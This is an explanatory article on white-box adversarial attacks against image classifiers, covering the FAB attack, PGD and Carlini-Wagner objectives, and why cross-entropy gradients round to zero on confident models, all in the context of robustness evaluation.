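# The FAB attack and other adversarial attacks on differences between class scores

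## What does an adversarial attack on a classifier optimise?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is an algorithm that changes an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the classifier puts it in the wrong class. Researchers have studied such changes to the inputs of neural networks since about 2013. They also use attacks to measure how well a model resists them, for example by attacking a thousand test images and counting how many the model still gets right. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced one attack used for this purpose, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB. It differed from the most popular attack of the time in two independent ways. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than accepting any under a preset limit, and it is guided by the difference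 between two class scores rather than by the training loss.

### Scores, probabilities and the decision

A classifier with $K$ classes takes an input $x$ (for an image, a list of $d$ pixel intensities) and returns a score $z_k(x)$, called a logit, for each class $k$. It predicts the class with the highest score, $\arg\max_k z_k(x)$.

That rule has no need of probabilities, but most networks end with a softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive numbers summing to one:

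$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability at all. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class $c$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,c) = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

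A classifier with three classes might give a photograph of a cat scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. The probabilities are then about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the loss is 0.14. The score difference between a wrong class $l$ and the true class $c$ is $z_l - z_c$, which is $-2$ for dog and $-4$ for fox. It is negative while the true class scores higher than $l$ and zero on the decision boundary between them, the set of inputs where the prediction changes from one class to the other. The logit margin is the true class's score minus the highest wrong score, here 2, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is right. To fool this classifier, an attacker has to change the image until the dog or fox score reaches the cat score.

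Papers sometimes place the logits at the "penultimate" or second-last layer, which is confusing because people count layers in two ways. If the softmax counts as the last layer, the penultimate output is the logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the whole network as $\mathrm{softmax}(Z(x))$, where $Z$ is the output of everything except the softmax, and *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) describes logits as the output at the second-last layer. Other writers don't count the softmax, so the last layer is the linear map $z = Wh + b$ and "penultimate" refers to its input, the hidden features $h$. *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection* (2019) uses a less ambiguous name for this input, "pre-logits". Usage can vary even within a paper. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily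 Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner first make the softmax the final layer and then describe the logits as the outputs of the final layer. FAB and the margin-based attacks (attacks whose objective is a score difference) work on $z$. Their gradients pass through $h$ on the way back to the pixels, but the objective sets no particular target for $h$.

### What the attacker may do

These are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture and every parameter. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of any score, or of any function of the scores, which gives the rate at which that value changes with each pixel. Most real attackers know less. But *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model that resists an attacker with full knowledge also resists one without it, while resisting the weaker attacker does not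 guarantee resisting the stronger one.

The attacker also faces a limit on the size of the change $\delta = x' - x$. The usual measure is an $l_p$ norm,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p=1$ this is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and for $p=2$ it is Euclidean distance. The $l_\infty$ norm, the limiting case, is the largest change to any single pixel. The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. On a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with intensities from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an $l_\infty$ distance of 0.1, an $l_2$ distance of 2.8 and an $l_1$ distance of 78.4. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in all three. An $l_\infty$ limit of 0.1 therefore allows the shift but not the single-pixel change, and an $l_1$ limit of 1 does the opposite.

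The changed image must still be valid, so every pixel must stay in the range $0 \le x_i \le 1$. The set of valid inputs is a $d$-dimensional box, known in this literature as "the box". An adversarial example for $x$ is an input $x'$ in the box, within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, to which the classifier assigns a class other than $c$.

For $l_\infty$, the budget $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into solid grey and no classifier can do better than guess. Pictures stop being recognisable well before that. Carlini and colleagues say this happens at around 0.2 for most images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. Experiments on that dataset often use 8/255, about 0.03. Carlini and Wagner follow earlier work in treating these norms as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, though they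 add that no distance metric measures this perfectly. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers need not respect such limits, but argue that a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

### Any error within a budget, or the nearest error

An attacker can now pose two different problems. A fixed-budget attack sets $\varepsilon$ in advance and asks for any error within that distance. "The classifier is wrong" is a yes-or-no condition with no slope to climb, so the attacker picks a differentiable stand-in $L$, such as the cross-entropy loss, and solves

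$$\max_{x'} \; L(z(x'), c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \text{ in the box.}$$

Some papers, including *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), call this a "maximum-confidence attack" because after the search finds a misclassification, it continues towards a more confident one.

A minimum-norm attack sets no budget. It asks for the nearest error:

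$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{l \ne c} z_l(x+\delta) \;\ge\; z_c(x+\delta), \quad x+\delta \text{ in the box.}$$

The constraint requires the score difference $z_l - z_c$ to be zero or above for at least one wrong class $l$. It doesn't involve the training loss, but a minimum-norm attack does not have to follow score differences. Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial examples in image classifiers, posed a minimum-distance problem. According to Carlini and Wagner, Szegedy's group found it too hard to solve directly, so they minimised a weighted sum of squared distance and a loss, for which cross-entropy is a common choice, and searched over the weight for the closest adversarial image.

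Either problem can be untargeted, where any wrong class will do, or targeted, where the attacker aims for a specific class. Untargeted attacks often work by lowering confidence in the right answer, and targeted ones by raising confidence in a chosen wrong answer. Carlini and colleagues note that even when any error would count, targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run.

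Solving the minimum-norm problem exactly is NP-hard for any non-trivial network. For some kinds of network, it can be rewritten as a mixed-integer program, but solving that takes too much computation at the sizes people use. So every practical attack is a heuristic. It finds an error at some distance $d(x)$ but may miss a nearer one, so $d(x)$ is an upper bound on the minimum distance. Similarly, a fixed-budget attack's failure to find an error within $\varepsilon$ does not prove that none exists.

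### From distances to robust accuracy

The usual summary of an evaluation is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at budget $\varepsilon$. A lower figure means a stronger attack. After a minimum-norm attack, robust accuracy is a matter of counting. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it for a test set $D$ as

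$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\{d(x) > \varepsilon\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. An input that the model gets wrong with no attack at all has distance zero. Suppose an attack on five images returns distances 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07. Robust accuracy is then 80% at $\varepsilon = 0$, 60% at 0.015, 40% at 0.03 and 20% at 0.05. One run has fixed the whole curve, because the attack never used $\varepsilon$ and the evaluator can slide the threshold afterwards.

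A fixed-budget run gives much less information. If it succeeds at 8/255, the error it found may lie at the edge of the allowed region, so the evaluator can't tell whether 4/255 would have been enough. If it fails, the attack might still succeed at 10/255. The evaluator has to run it again for each budget. To save work, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over the budget for each image. Croce and Hein note in the FAB paper that if an attack succeeds on an image at one budget, that image is also vulnerable at every larger one, so runs at larger budgets can skip it.

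Without that shortcut, FAB still takes less time than running a fixed-budget attack at several budgets, but the difference is smaller than the number of runs would suggest. Croce and Hein timed both kinds of attack with 100 restarts each, giving each run about the same number of passes through the network. For the $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ norms on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the fixed-budget attack took 31,900 seconds to cover five budgets, and FAB took 12,093 seconds for its single run. FAB was therefore about 2.6 times as fast, not 5 times. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was about 2.4 times as fast.

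Most published comparisons still report results at a single $\varepsilon$, which can mislead because the curves of two models may cross. Scionis and colleagues varied the budget to test how much it affects the rankings from AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. Under the $l_2$ norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and under $l_\infty$ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. A minimum-norm attack reveals such changes without extra computation. However, the distances it finds are upper bounds, so every point on the curve is also an upper bound, and a weak attack will overstate the model's robustness at every budget.

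### Projected gradient descent

The fixed-budget attack in those timings was projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard test. For the $l_\infty$ norm, one step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, c)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the objective $L$ rises, and its sign shows only whether each pixel should go up or down. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient then moves by the same amount, the step size $\eta$. The result may lie outside the allowed set $S$ (the points of the box within $\varepsilon$ of the original), so the projection $P_S$ moves it back to the nearest point of $S$. For $l_\infty$, the projection clips each pixel separately. For $l_2$, the attack replaces the sign with the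 gradient divided by its length. The objective is usually the cross-entropy loss, but the formula works with any differentiable $L$, so a fixed-budget attack can also use score differences.

PGD's step size is a free parameter. For the FAB paper, Croce and Hein tried $\varepsilon/t$ for $t$ = 1, 2, 4, 10, 25 and 75, and chose $\varepsilon/10$ for $l_\infty$, $\varepsilon/4$ for $l_2$ and $\varepsilon/2$ for $l_1$. At $\varepsilon/10$, a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after ten steps, but they ran PGD for 150 steps in most of their experiments. In a companion paper, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute cases where PGD badly overestimates robustness to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy objective.

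The loss can have many local maxima in $S$, so researchers commonly run PGD with restarts, meaning several runs from random points in $S$, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 restarts on each of a handful of images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The maxima they found lay far apart, yet the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD does. This is good evidence about how high the loss gets on a few networks, but it doesn't address whether a high loss is the right thing to look for.

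The same authors turned the attack into a defence. Adversarial training fits the model's parameters $\theta$ to the worst inputs that an attack can find around each training image:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)} \; \max_{\delta} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, c),$$

with PGD doing the inner maximisation over the allowed perturbations. Their best MNIST model kept an accuracy of more than 89% against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 model kept 46%.

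Other defences only looked strong because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are zero or point in unhelpful directions although adversarial examples exist close by. An attack like PGD then fails to find those examples, so measured robust accuracy stays high. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described several forms of masking and found ways around them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Masking can arise by accident, and according to Carlini and colleagues, a weak version of adversarial training can produce it. They recommend running a gradient-free attack alongside the white-box one. A white-box attacker has strictly more information and should do at least as well, so if the gradient-free attack succeeds on images where the gradient-based attack failed, gradient masking is probably the cause.

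## Why follow a score difference instead of the training loss?

PGD usually increases the cross-entropy loss by following its gradient, which is a weighted sum of the gradients of score differences. An attack on a score difference uses the same gradients with different weights. When a classifier is very confident, the weights in the loss gradient are all so small that a computer rounds the sum to zero.

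### What the cross-entropy gradient contains

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -\nabla z_c + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \nabla z_j = -(1-p_c)\,\nabla z_c + \sum_{i \ne c} p_i \nabla z_i.$$

The probabilities sum to one, so $1-p_c$ is the combined probability of the wrong classes. Sharing out the true-class term among them gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \ne c} p_i \, \nabla (z_i - z_c).$$

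Each wrong class contributes the gradient of its own score difference, multiplied by its probability, to the gradient of the training loss. In the cat photograph from earlier, dog has a weight of 0.117 and fox 0.016, so the dog difference counts about seven times as much as the fox difference. The weights add up to only 0.133, and this total shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer.

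With two classes the sum has a single term, $p_l \nabla(z_l - z_c)$, which differs from the gradient of the score difference only in length. PGD ignores the length, so it takes the same step whichever objective it follows. An attack that checks whether its objective has gone up also gets the same answer from either one, because the two-class loss equals $\log(1 + e^{z_l - z_c})$, which rises whenever the score difference rises. Both results assume exact arithmetic. The choice of objective would matter to an attack that multiplied the raw gradient by a fixed step size, because following the loss would make it move very slowly wherever $p_l$ is small.

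With three or more classes the directions can differ. Take scores of 5, 4 and 3, with the first class true, which give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the image has just two pixels, and the score differences of the second and third classes have gradients $(1,1)$ and $(3,0)$. Then

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} \approx 0.245\,(1,1) + 0.090\,(3,0) \approx (0.51,\ 0.24).$$

An attack that lowers the logit margin considers only the runner-up class and moves in the direction $(1,1)$. The cross-entropy gradient is larger for the first pixel because the third class has a steep score difference, despite its 9% probability. The two objectives would therefore give different steps in an $l_2$ attack but the same step in an $l_\infty$ attack, because both gradients have two positive entries. If the third class's gradient were $(3,-3)$ instead, the cross-entropy gradient would be about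 $(0.51, -0.03)$, and the two $l_\infty$ attacks would move the second pixel in opposite directions.

Mixing in other classes can help, because the class with the second-highest score isn't always the easiest to reach. In this last variant, if the scores change linearly, the cross-entropy step makes the third class tie with the true class after changing each pixel by 1/3, while the margin step has to change each pixel by 1/2 to make the runner-up tie. The stronger argument against cross-entropy concerns the size of the weights.

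### When the gradient rounds to zero

If the classifier multiplies its scores by 200 for every input, the three scores here become 1000, 800 and 600, and its predictions and adversarial examples stay the same. The score-difference gradients become $(200,200)$ and $(600,0)$, which point in the same directions as before. But the probabilities of the wrong classes fall to $e^{-200}$ and $e^{-400}$, about $10^{-87}$ and $10^{-174}$. The smallest positive number in single precision, the 32-bit format common in deep learning, is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. Both probabilities therefore round to zero, the true class's probability rounds to one, and the cross-entropy gradient is exactly $(0,0)$. Taking the gradient's sign doesn't help, because the sign of zero is zero.

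Part of the gradient disappears at much lower confidence. Software typically computes the gradient in its first form, where the true-class term has the coefficient $p_c - 1$. With two classes and a gap of $g = z_c - z_l$,

$$p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so adding less than $2^{-24}$ (about $6 \times 10^{-8}$) to 1 leaves 1. Once $g$ exceeds $24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$, $p_c$ is exactly 1 and the true-class term becomes zero. The wrong class's probability, about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ at a gap of 17, stays nonzero because the format represents numbers near zero much more finely than numbers near one. The remaining term, $p_l \nabla z_l$, directs the attack to raise the wrong class's score but no longer to lower the true class's. A change that raises both scores equally then counts as progress, although it brings the input no closer to the boundary.

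The remaining half becomes zero at a gap between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware treats the smallest numbers. This does not affect the gradient of $z_l - z_c$, whose coefficients are 1 and $-1$ at any level of confidence. Rescaling the scores can therefore stop PGD but does not affect FAB, as Croce and Hein confirmed on a model by Pang and colleagues.

### Defensive distillation and the Carlini–Wagner objective

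The preference for score differences goes back to a defence that enlarged the scores in this way. Defensive distillation trains a first network with a modified softmax that divides every score by a constant $T$, the temperature. It then trains a second network of the same shape, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. After training, the second network runs with $T = 1$. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reports that this shrank the gradients available to an attacker by factors of up to $10^{30}$. On one of the paper's two test networks, the share of input features that an attack had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%.

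To produce confident probabilities despite the division by $T$, the second network learns scores about $T$ times as large. At $T = 100$, Carlini and Wagner measured an average sum of absolute scores of 482, compared with 5.8 without distillation. When the network runs at $T = 1$, the softmax saturates and the gradient usually rounds to zero, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

An obvious fix is to undo the scaling. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the scores by $T$ before the softmax and made two smaller changes to an existing attack that alters a few pixels at a time. Distillation had cut that attack's success rate to 0.45%. The modified attack made the network predict a chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

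The original form of that attack already used the logits, yet it also failed on distilled networks. It compared the rise in the target score with the sum of the changes in all the other scores, including those of classes with no chance of being predicted. It would not change a pixel that raised the target score by 10 if that also raised the least likely class's score by 15. So besides bypassing the softmax, an attack has to concentrate on the classes with a realistic chance of being predicted. Cross-entropy does this through the probabilities, and a logit difference does it by using the highest score among the other classes.

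In their main paper on the subject, Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives. They wanted the smallest change that would produce a chosen target class $t$, so they minimised

$$\|\delta\|_p + a\, f(x+\delta),$$

where $f$ should fall to zero or below exactly when the classifier chooses $t$, and the constant $a$ balances success against distance. They ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each value of $a$ and used 20 rounds of binary search to find the best value. They did this for 1,000 random instances, on ordinary networks without distillation. The table gives the MNIST results for randomly chosen target classes under the method they adopted for keeping pixels in the box. The mean distances cover only the successful attacks.

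| Objective | What it measures | Mean $l_2$ distance | Success |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| $f_1$ | cross-entropy loss | 4.35 | 100% |
| $f_2$ | highest other probability minus $p_t$, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| $f_3$ | a smooth version of $f_2$ | 3.47 | 44% |
| $f_4$ | $0.5 - p_t$, cut off at zero | 4.03 | 55% |
| $f_5$ | a logarithm of the target probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| $f_6$ | highest other score minus $z_t$, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
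| $f_7$ | a smooth version of $f_6$ | 3.53 | 100% |

Carlini and Wagner chose $f_6$, the logit difference. They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives, which is hard to reconcile with their results. Cross-entropy always succeeded, though at a distance 25% greater than $f_6$, while three objectives based directly on probabilities failed about half the time. Two of the printed formulas also contain errors. Minimising $f_1$ as printed would drive the image away from the target class, and $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so it is unclear exactly what they ran under those two names. This doesn't affect the good results for the two logit differences.

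This happens, they argue, because no single value of $a$ suits cross-entropy for a whole search. The attack can leave the original image only if $a$ exceeds one divided by the size of the gradient of $f$. They measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A constant of about a million lets the search start, but as the gradient grows, the same constant makes the search reduce $f$ greedily and neglect distance. With logits, the target's score changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example (correlation above 0.9), so the slope stays roughly constant and one value of $a$ works throughout.

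This argument applies to attacks that add a distance to a loss. PGD has no constant to balance the two, and it discards the length of the gradient. The mixture of classes also affects PGD, but rounding is the bigger problem.

The final attack uses a slightly more general objective,

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the score-difference term in the Carlini-Wagner attack stops decreasing once the target class has the highest score. With a larger $\kappa$, it keeps decreasing until the target leads by $\kappa$. The attack with $\kappa = 0$ succeeded every time on distilled networks, although distillation increased the average $l_2$ distance for random targets from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

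### Evidence that rounding can defeat an attack

Rescaling the scores tests for this problem, because it changes what the attack computes without changing the classifier's decisions. Croce and Hein tried this on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They divided the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, ran 100 iterations of $l_\infty$ PGD on the cross-entropy loss each time, and recorded the robust accuracy on 1,000 images at a budget of 0.031. They also counted the zeros in the gradients of the correctly classified images. Without rescaling, nearly every entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The true robust accuracy is the same for all four versions, so the differences must come from the attack.

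The error can be large. On the full test set, the unscaled model classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, lowered accuracy only to 79.67% when it followed the cross-entropy loss. FAB, targeting one wrong class at a time, lowered it to 40.73%. Even Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 47.99%.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found that this also happens in ordinary classifiers with no defence. Their models classify greyscale images of voting-ballot bubbles, 40 by 50 pixels, as marked or unmarked. The researchers attacked 500 marked and 500 unmarked bubbles with APGD, using either cross-entropy or the plain difference between the two scores. They raised the $l_\infty$ budget as far as 255/255, at which the attacker can set every pixel to any value. Robust accuracy should then be zero,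 because the attacker can turn a blank bubble into a filled one.

Against a ResNet-20, a common type of convolutional network, the cross-entropy attack still failed. At the unlimited budget, robust accuracy was 100% for the network trained only on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, and 64.4% for the one also trained on ambiguous marks. Following the score difference instead brought both to zero. On the network trained with ambiguous marks, the cross-entropy attack even did worse as its budget grew, with robust accuracy rising from 16.8% at 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. A larger budget can't make the attacker's problem harder, so robust accuracy that rises with the budget is a sign that the attack is malfunctioning.

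This comparison is especially informative because the task has only two classes, so the two objectives have the same gradient direction and rise and fall together. In exact arithmetic, they should produce the same results apart from random variation. The results agreed at every budget on a linear support vector machine and differed by at most 0.2 percentage points on one of the two transformer models. On the other transformer, there was a clear gap at the smallest budget, with 24.3% for cross-entropy and 1.1% for the score difference. In a separate run of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, Mahmood and colleagues checked the gradients of the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles and found that they were exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 images.

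They also traced the rounding by hand for two similar-looking marks. One had scores of 49.2 and $-48.6$, a gap of about 98, and its wrong-class probability rounded to zero. The other had scores of 18.5 and $-18.1$, and its wrong-class probability was about $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$, still enough to give a non-zero gradient. They note that starting from a random point does not reliably solve the problem, because zero gradients are so common that the search can run into another one after its first step. In the network trained with ambiguous marks, only 179 of the 1,000 bubbles had a zero gradient at the start. Many of the failed attacks on that network must therefore have gone wrong later, and the disappearance of the true-class term at moderate gaps may have contributed.

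### Before and after the class changes

Attacks on the cross-entropy loss don't all fade at the same point. The analysis so far concerns an untargeted attack. A targeted attack lowers the loss of its chosen class $t$, and the same algebra gives

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_t) = \sum_{i \ne t} p_i \, \nabla (z_i - z_t).$$

When an image is confidently classified, $p_c$ is close to 1, so the cross-entropy gradient is almost exactly $\nabla(z_c - z_t)$. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) derive this in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* and show that the gradient fades once the classifier becomes confident in the target class. Taking its sign doesn't solve this, because the computer eventually rounds the gradient to zero. They attribute cross-entropy's fast start to lowering the current class's score while raising the target's. That is an advantage over raising the target's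 score alone, but a logit difference pushes in the same direction at the start.

Results on defensive distillation conflict. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a simple targeted attack using the sign of the gradient also gets past distillation, which fits the formula. Carlini and Wagner, however, found that the standard targeted attack on cross-entropy failed because its gradients were zero. The one-step sign attack failed even after they divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why. Implementation may account for part of the conflict. A program loses the gradient if it rounds $p_t$ to zero before taking the log, but not if it computes $\log p_t$ directly from the logits. Carlini and Wagner also measured a gradient of $2^{-20}$ near the original image, which one would expect from the true class's loss or from $p_t$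 itself, but not from a stably computed targeted cross-entropy loss.

For an untargeted attack, the total weight $1 - p_c$ is smallest at the start, when guidance would be most useful. It reaches one half on the boundary between two evenly matched classes and approaches one when the image is well inside the wrong class. Maximizing cross-entropy therefore keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class after the prediction has changed. The Carlini–Wagner objective with $\kappa = 0$ stops decreasing at the boundary, and FAB is designed to search for the boundary.

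Once an image is misclassified, raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong class doesn't help an evaluator who only counts errors on a fixed classifier, and it hinders one who wants the smallest change. It can help against defences that add randomness, because an image that has barely crossed the boundary may return to its true class on the next run. Croce and Hein found that cross-entropy was the strongest objective in all nine of their tests on such defences. But maximising an untargeted logit margin with no cut-off also keeps moving the image past the boundary, so this movement can't by itself explain why cross-entropy did better in those tests than an objective built from score differences. Confident errors are also useful for attacking one network with images made for another, and Carlini and Wagner raised $\kappa$ for that purpose.

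## How does FAB choose which score difference to follow?

A classifier with $K$ classes has $K-1$ score differences that an attacker can use, one for each wrong class. Cross-entropy combines them all, while the logit margin uses only the one for the highest-scoring wrong class. FAB estimates how far the image is from the decision boundary between the correct class and each wrong class, then follows the score difference for the class whose boundary seems nearest.

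### The distance to a linearised boundary

In a neural network, the real boundary between the true class $c$ and a wrong class $l$ is usually a complicated surface, so FAB replaces it with a flat one. At the current point $x^{(k)}$, it computes the score difference and its gradient,

$$s_l = z_l(x^{(k)}) - z_c(x^{(k)}), \qquad w_l = \nabla z_l(x^{(k)}) - \nabla z_c(x^{(k)}),$$

and treats the score difference as if it changed at this rate everywhere. The linearised boundary is the set of points $x'$ that satisfy

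$$s_l + \langle w_l,\, x' - x^{(k)} \rangle = 0,$$

where the angle brackets multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. In two dimensions this set is a straight line, and in general it is a hyperplane.

To reach the hyperplane, a change $\delta$ has to satisfy $\langle w_l, \delta \rangle = -s_l$. Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can achieve:

$$|\langle w_l, \delta \rangle| \le \|w_l\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

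So $\|\delta\|_p$ must be at least $|s_l| / \|w_l\|_q$. In each of the three norms some change achieves exactly this value, which makes it the distance to the hyperplane:

$$r_l = \frac{|s_l|}{\|w_l\|_q}.$$

The denominator is the dual norm of the gradient. If the attacker measures distance in $l_\infty$, every pixel can move by the full amount at once, so the effects of all pixels add up and the dual norm is $l_1$. If the attacker measures distance in $l_1$, it is best to put the whole change into the pixel with the largest effect, so the dual norm is $l_\infty$, the largest absolute entry of the gradient. The $l_2$ norm is its own dual. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) explains the ratio as a distance divided by a speed, where the score difference is the distance the attack has to cover and the size of the gradient is its speed.

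FAB follows the class with the smallest ratio,

$$l^* = \arg\min_{l \ne c} \; r_l,$$

and projects the image towards that class's hyperplane. At the new point the scores and gradients are different, so FAB computes all the distances again and may switch to another class. The numerator needs its absolute value because FAB crosses the boundary during its search, and the score difference is positive on the far side.

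Croce and Hein took the idea from DeepFool, a 2016 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The idea relies on the linear approximation staying accurate as far as the boundary. Many networks use ReLU units, which make the scores exactly linear within a small region around each input, but the nearest adversarial example may lie well outside that region. An estimated distance of zero is always correct, because the score difference is then zero.

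### The choice in the three-class example

The earlier image has two pixels and class scores of 5, 4 and 3. The runner-up trails the true class by 1, and its score difference has the gradient $(1,1)$. The third class trails by 2, with the gradient $(3,0)$.

| Distance measured in | Runner-up | Third class | FAB follows |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| $l_\infty$ | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 | runner-up |
| $l_2$ | 1/√2 = 0.71 | 2/3 = 0.67 | third class |
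| $l_1$ | 1/1 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 | third class |

The choice depends on the norm, even for the same image and classifier. Only the first pixel affects the third class's score difference, so its distance is the same in all three norms. The runner-up's score difference depends equally on both pixels. Changing both instead of one therefore shortens its distance in $l_\infty$, where only the largest change counts, but not in $l_1$, where the changes are added together.

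In $l_2$, FAB changes only the first pixel, the margin attack changes both equally, and the cross-entropy attack takes a direction between the two. If the scores are exactly linear, FAB reaches the boundary after a distance of 0.67, the margin attack after 0.71, and a straight line along the cross-entropy gradient after 0.74. Mixing the two directions therefore gives a longer path here than either one alone. In $l_\infty$, all three attacks increase both pixels by the same amount and reach the boundary at 0.50.

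The rule helps in $l_\infty$ in the earlier variant, where the third class's gradient is $(3,-3)$. The third class's distance falls to 2/6, or 0.33, so FAB targets that class and does as well as the cross-entropy step did. The margin attack still targets the runner-up, which is farther away.

However, the formula ignores the box. Suppose the original example's pixels start at 0.5 and 0. To reach the third class's hyperplane, the first pixel would have to rise to 1.17, which is not a valid intensity. In $l_2$ the formula still puts the third class nearest, so FAB raises the first pixel to its maximum of 1. Both wrong classes now trail by 0.5, at estimated distances of 0.35 for the runner-up and 0.17 for the third class. FAB picks the third class again but can't raise the first pixel any further. Raising both pixels by 0.5 from their original values would give an adversarial example, because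 it brings the runner-up level with the true class. An attack aimed at the runner-up would find it, and so might a run of FAB from a different starting point. With thousands of pixels, a hyperplane is much less likely to miss the box altogether, but the box can still make the distance to a boundary larger than the formula's estimate.

### The rule in the published code

The AutoAttack code by Croce (2019) implements the formula almost literally. At each iteration it divides the absolute score differences by the dual norms of their gradients and takes the smallest result, without considering the box. It adds $10^{-12}$ to every denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The true class's difference from itself is zero, which would always be the smallest result, so Croce sets this difference to $10^{10}$ to ensure that FAB never selects it.

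Torchattacks, a public library of attacks, uses the same rule with the same constants. But it runs 10 iterations by default, compared with 100 in Croce's code, so its default attack is much shorter than the one in the published evaluations.

### The cost of comparing every class

To compare the distances, FAB needs the gradient of every class score at every iteration. These gradients form the Jacobian, a matrix with $K$ rows and $d$ columns. For CIFAR-10, with 10 classes and 3,072 pixel values per image, the Jacobian has 30,720 entries. ImageNet models have 1,000 classes and typically take 150,528 pixel values, so the Jacobian has about 150 million entries and takes up 600 megabytes per image in single precision. The code then subtracts the true class's gradient from every row and stores the result in a second array of the same size.

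Computing gradients for every class also takes time. Croce and Hein note that a single backward pass, the computation that carries gradients from the scores back to the pixels, can in principle give the whole Jacobian. They therefore count one backward pass per iteration when they estimate how much computation FAB needs. The PyTorch code instead runs a separate backward pass for each class, so 100 iterations take 1,000 backward passes on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 100,000 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

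Targeted FAB avoids this by fixing the rival class $t$ before the run. It needs only the gradient of $z_t - z_c$, which takes one backward pass regardless of the number of classes. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The name is a little misleading, because a targeted attack normally succeeds only if the model predicts the chosen class. Here $t$ only determines which boundary FAB moves toward, and any misclassification counts as a success.

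AutoAttack runs targeted FAB nine times, once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. The ranking uses only the scores, so the size of the gradients no longer affects the choice of class. By Melamed and colleagues' count, the nine runs take 900 backward and 1,827 forward passes per image.

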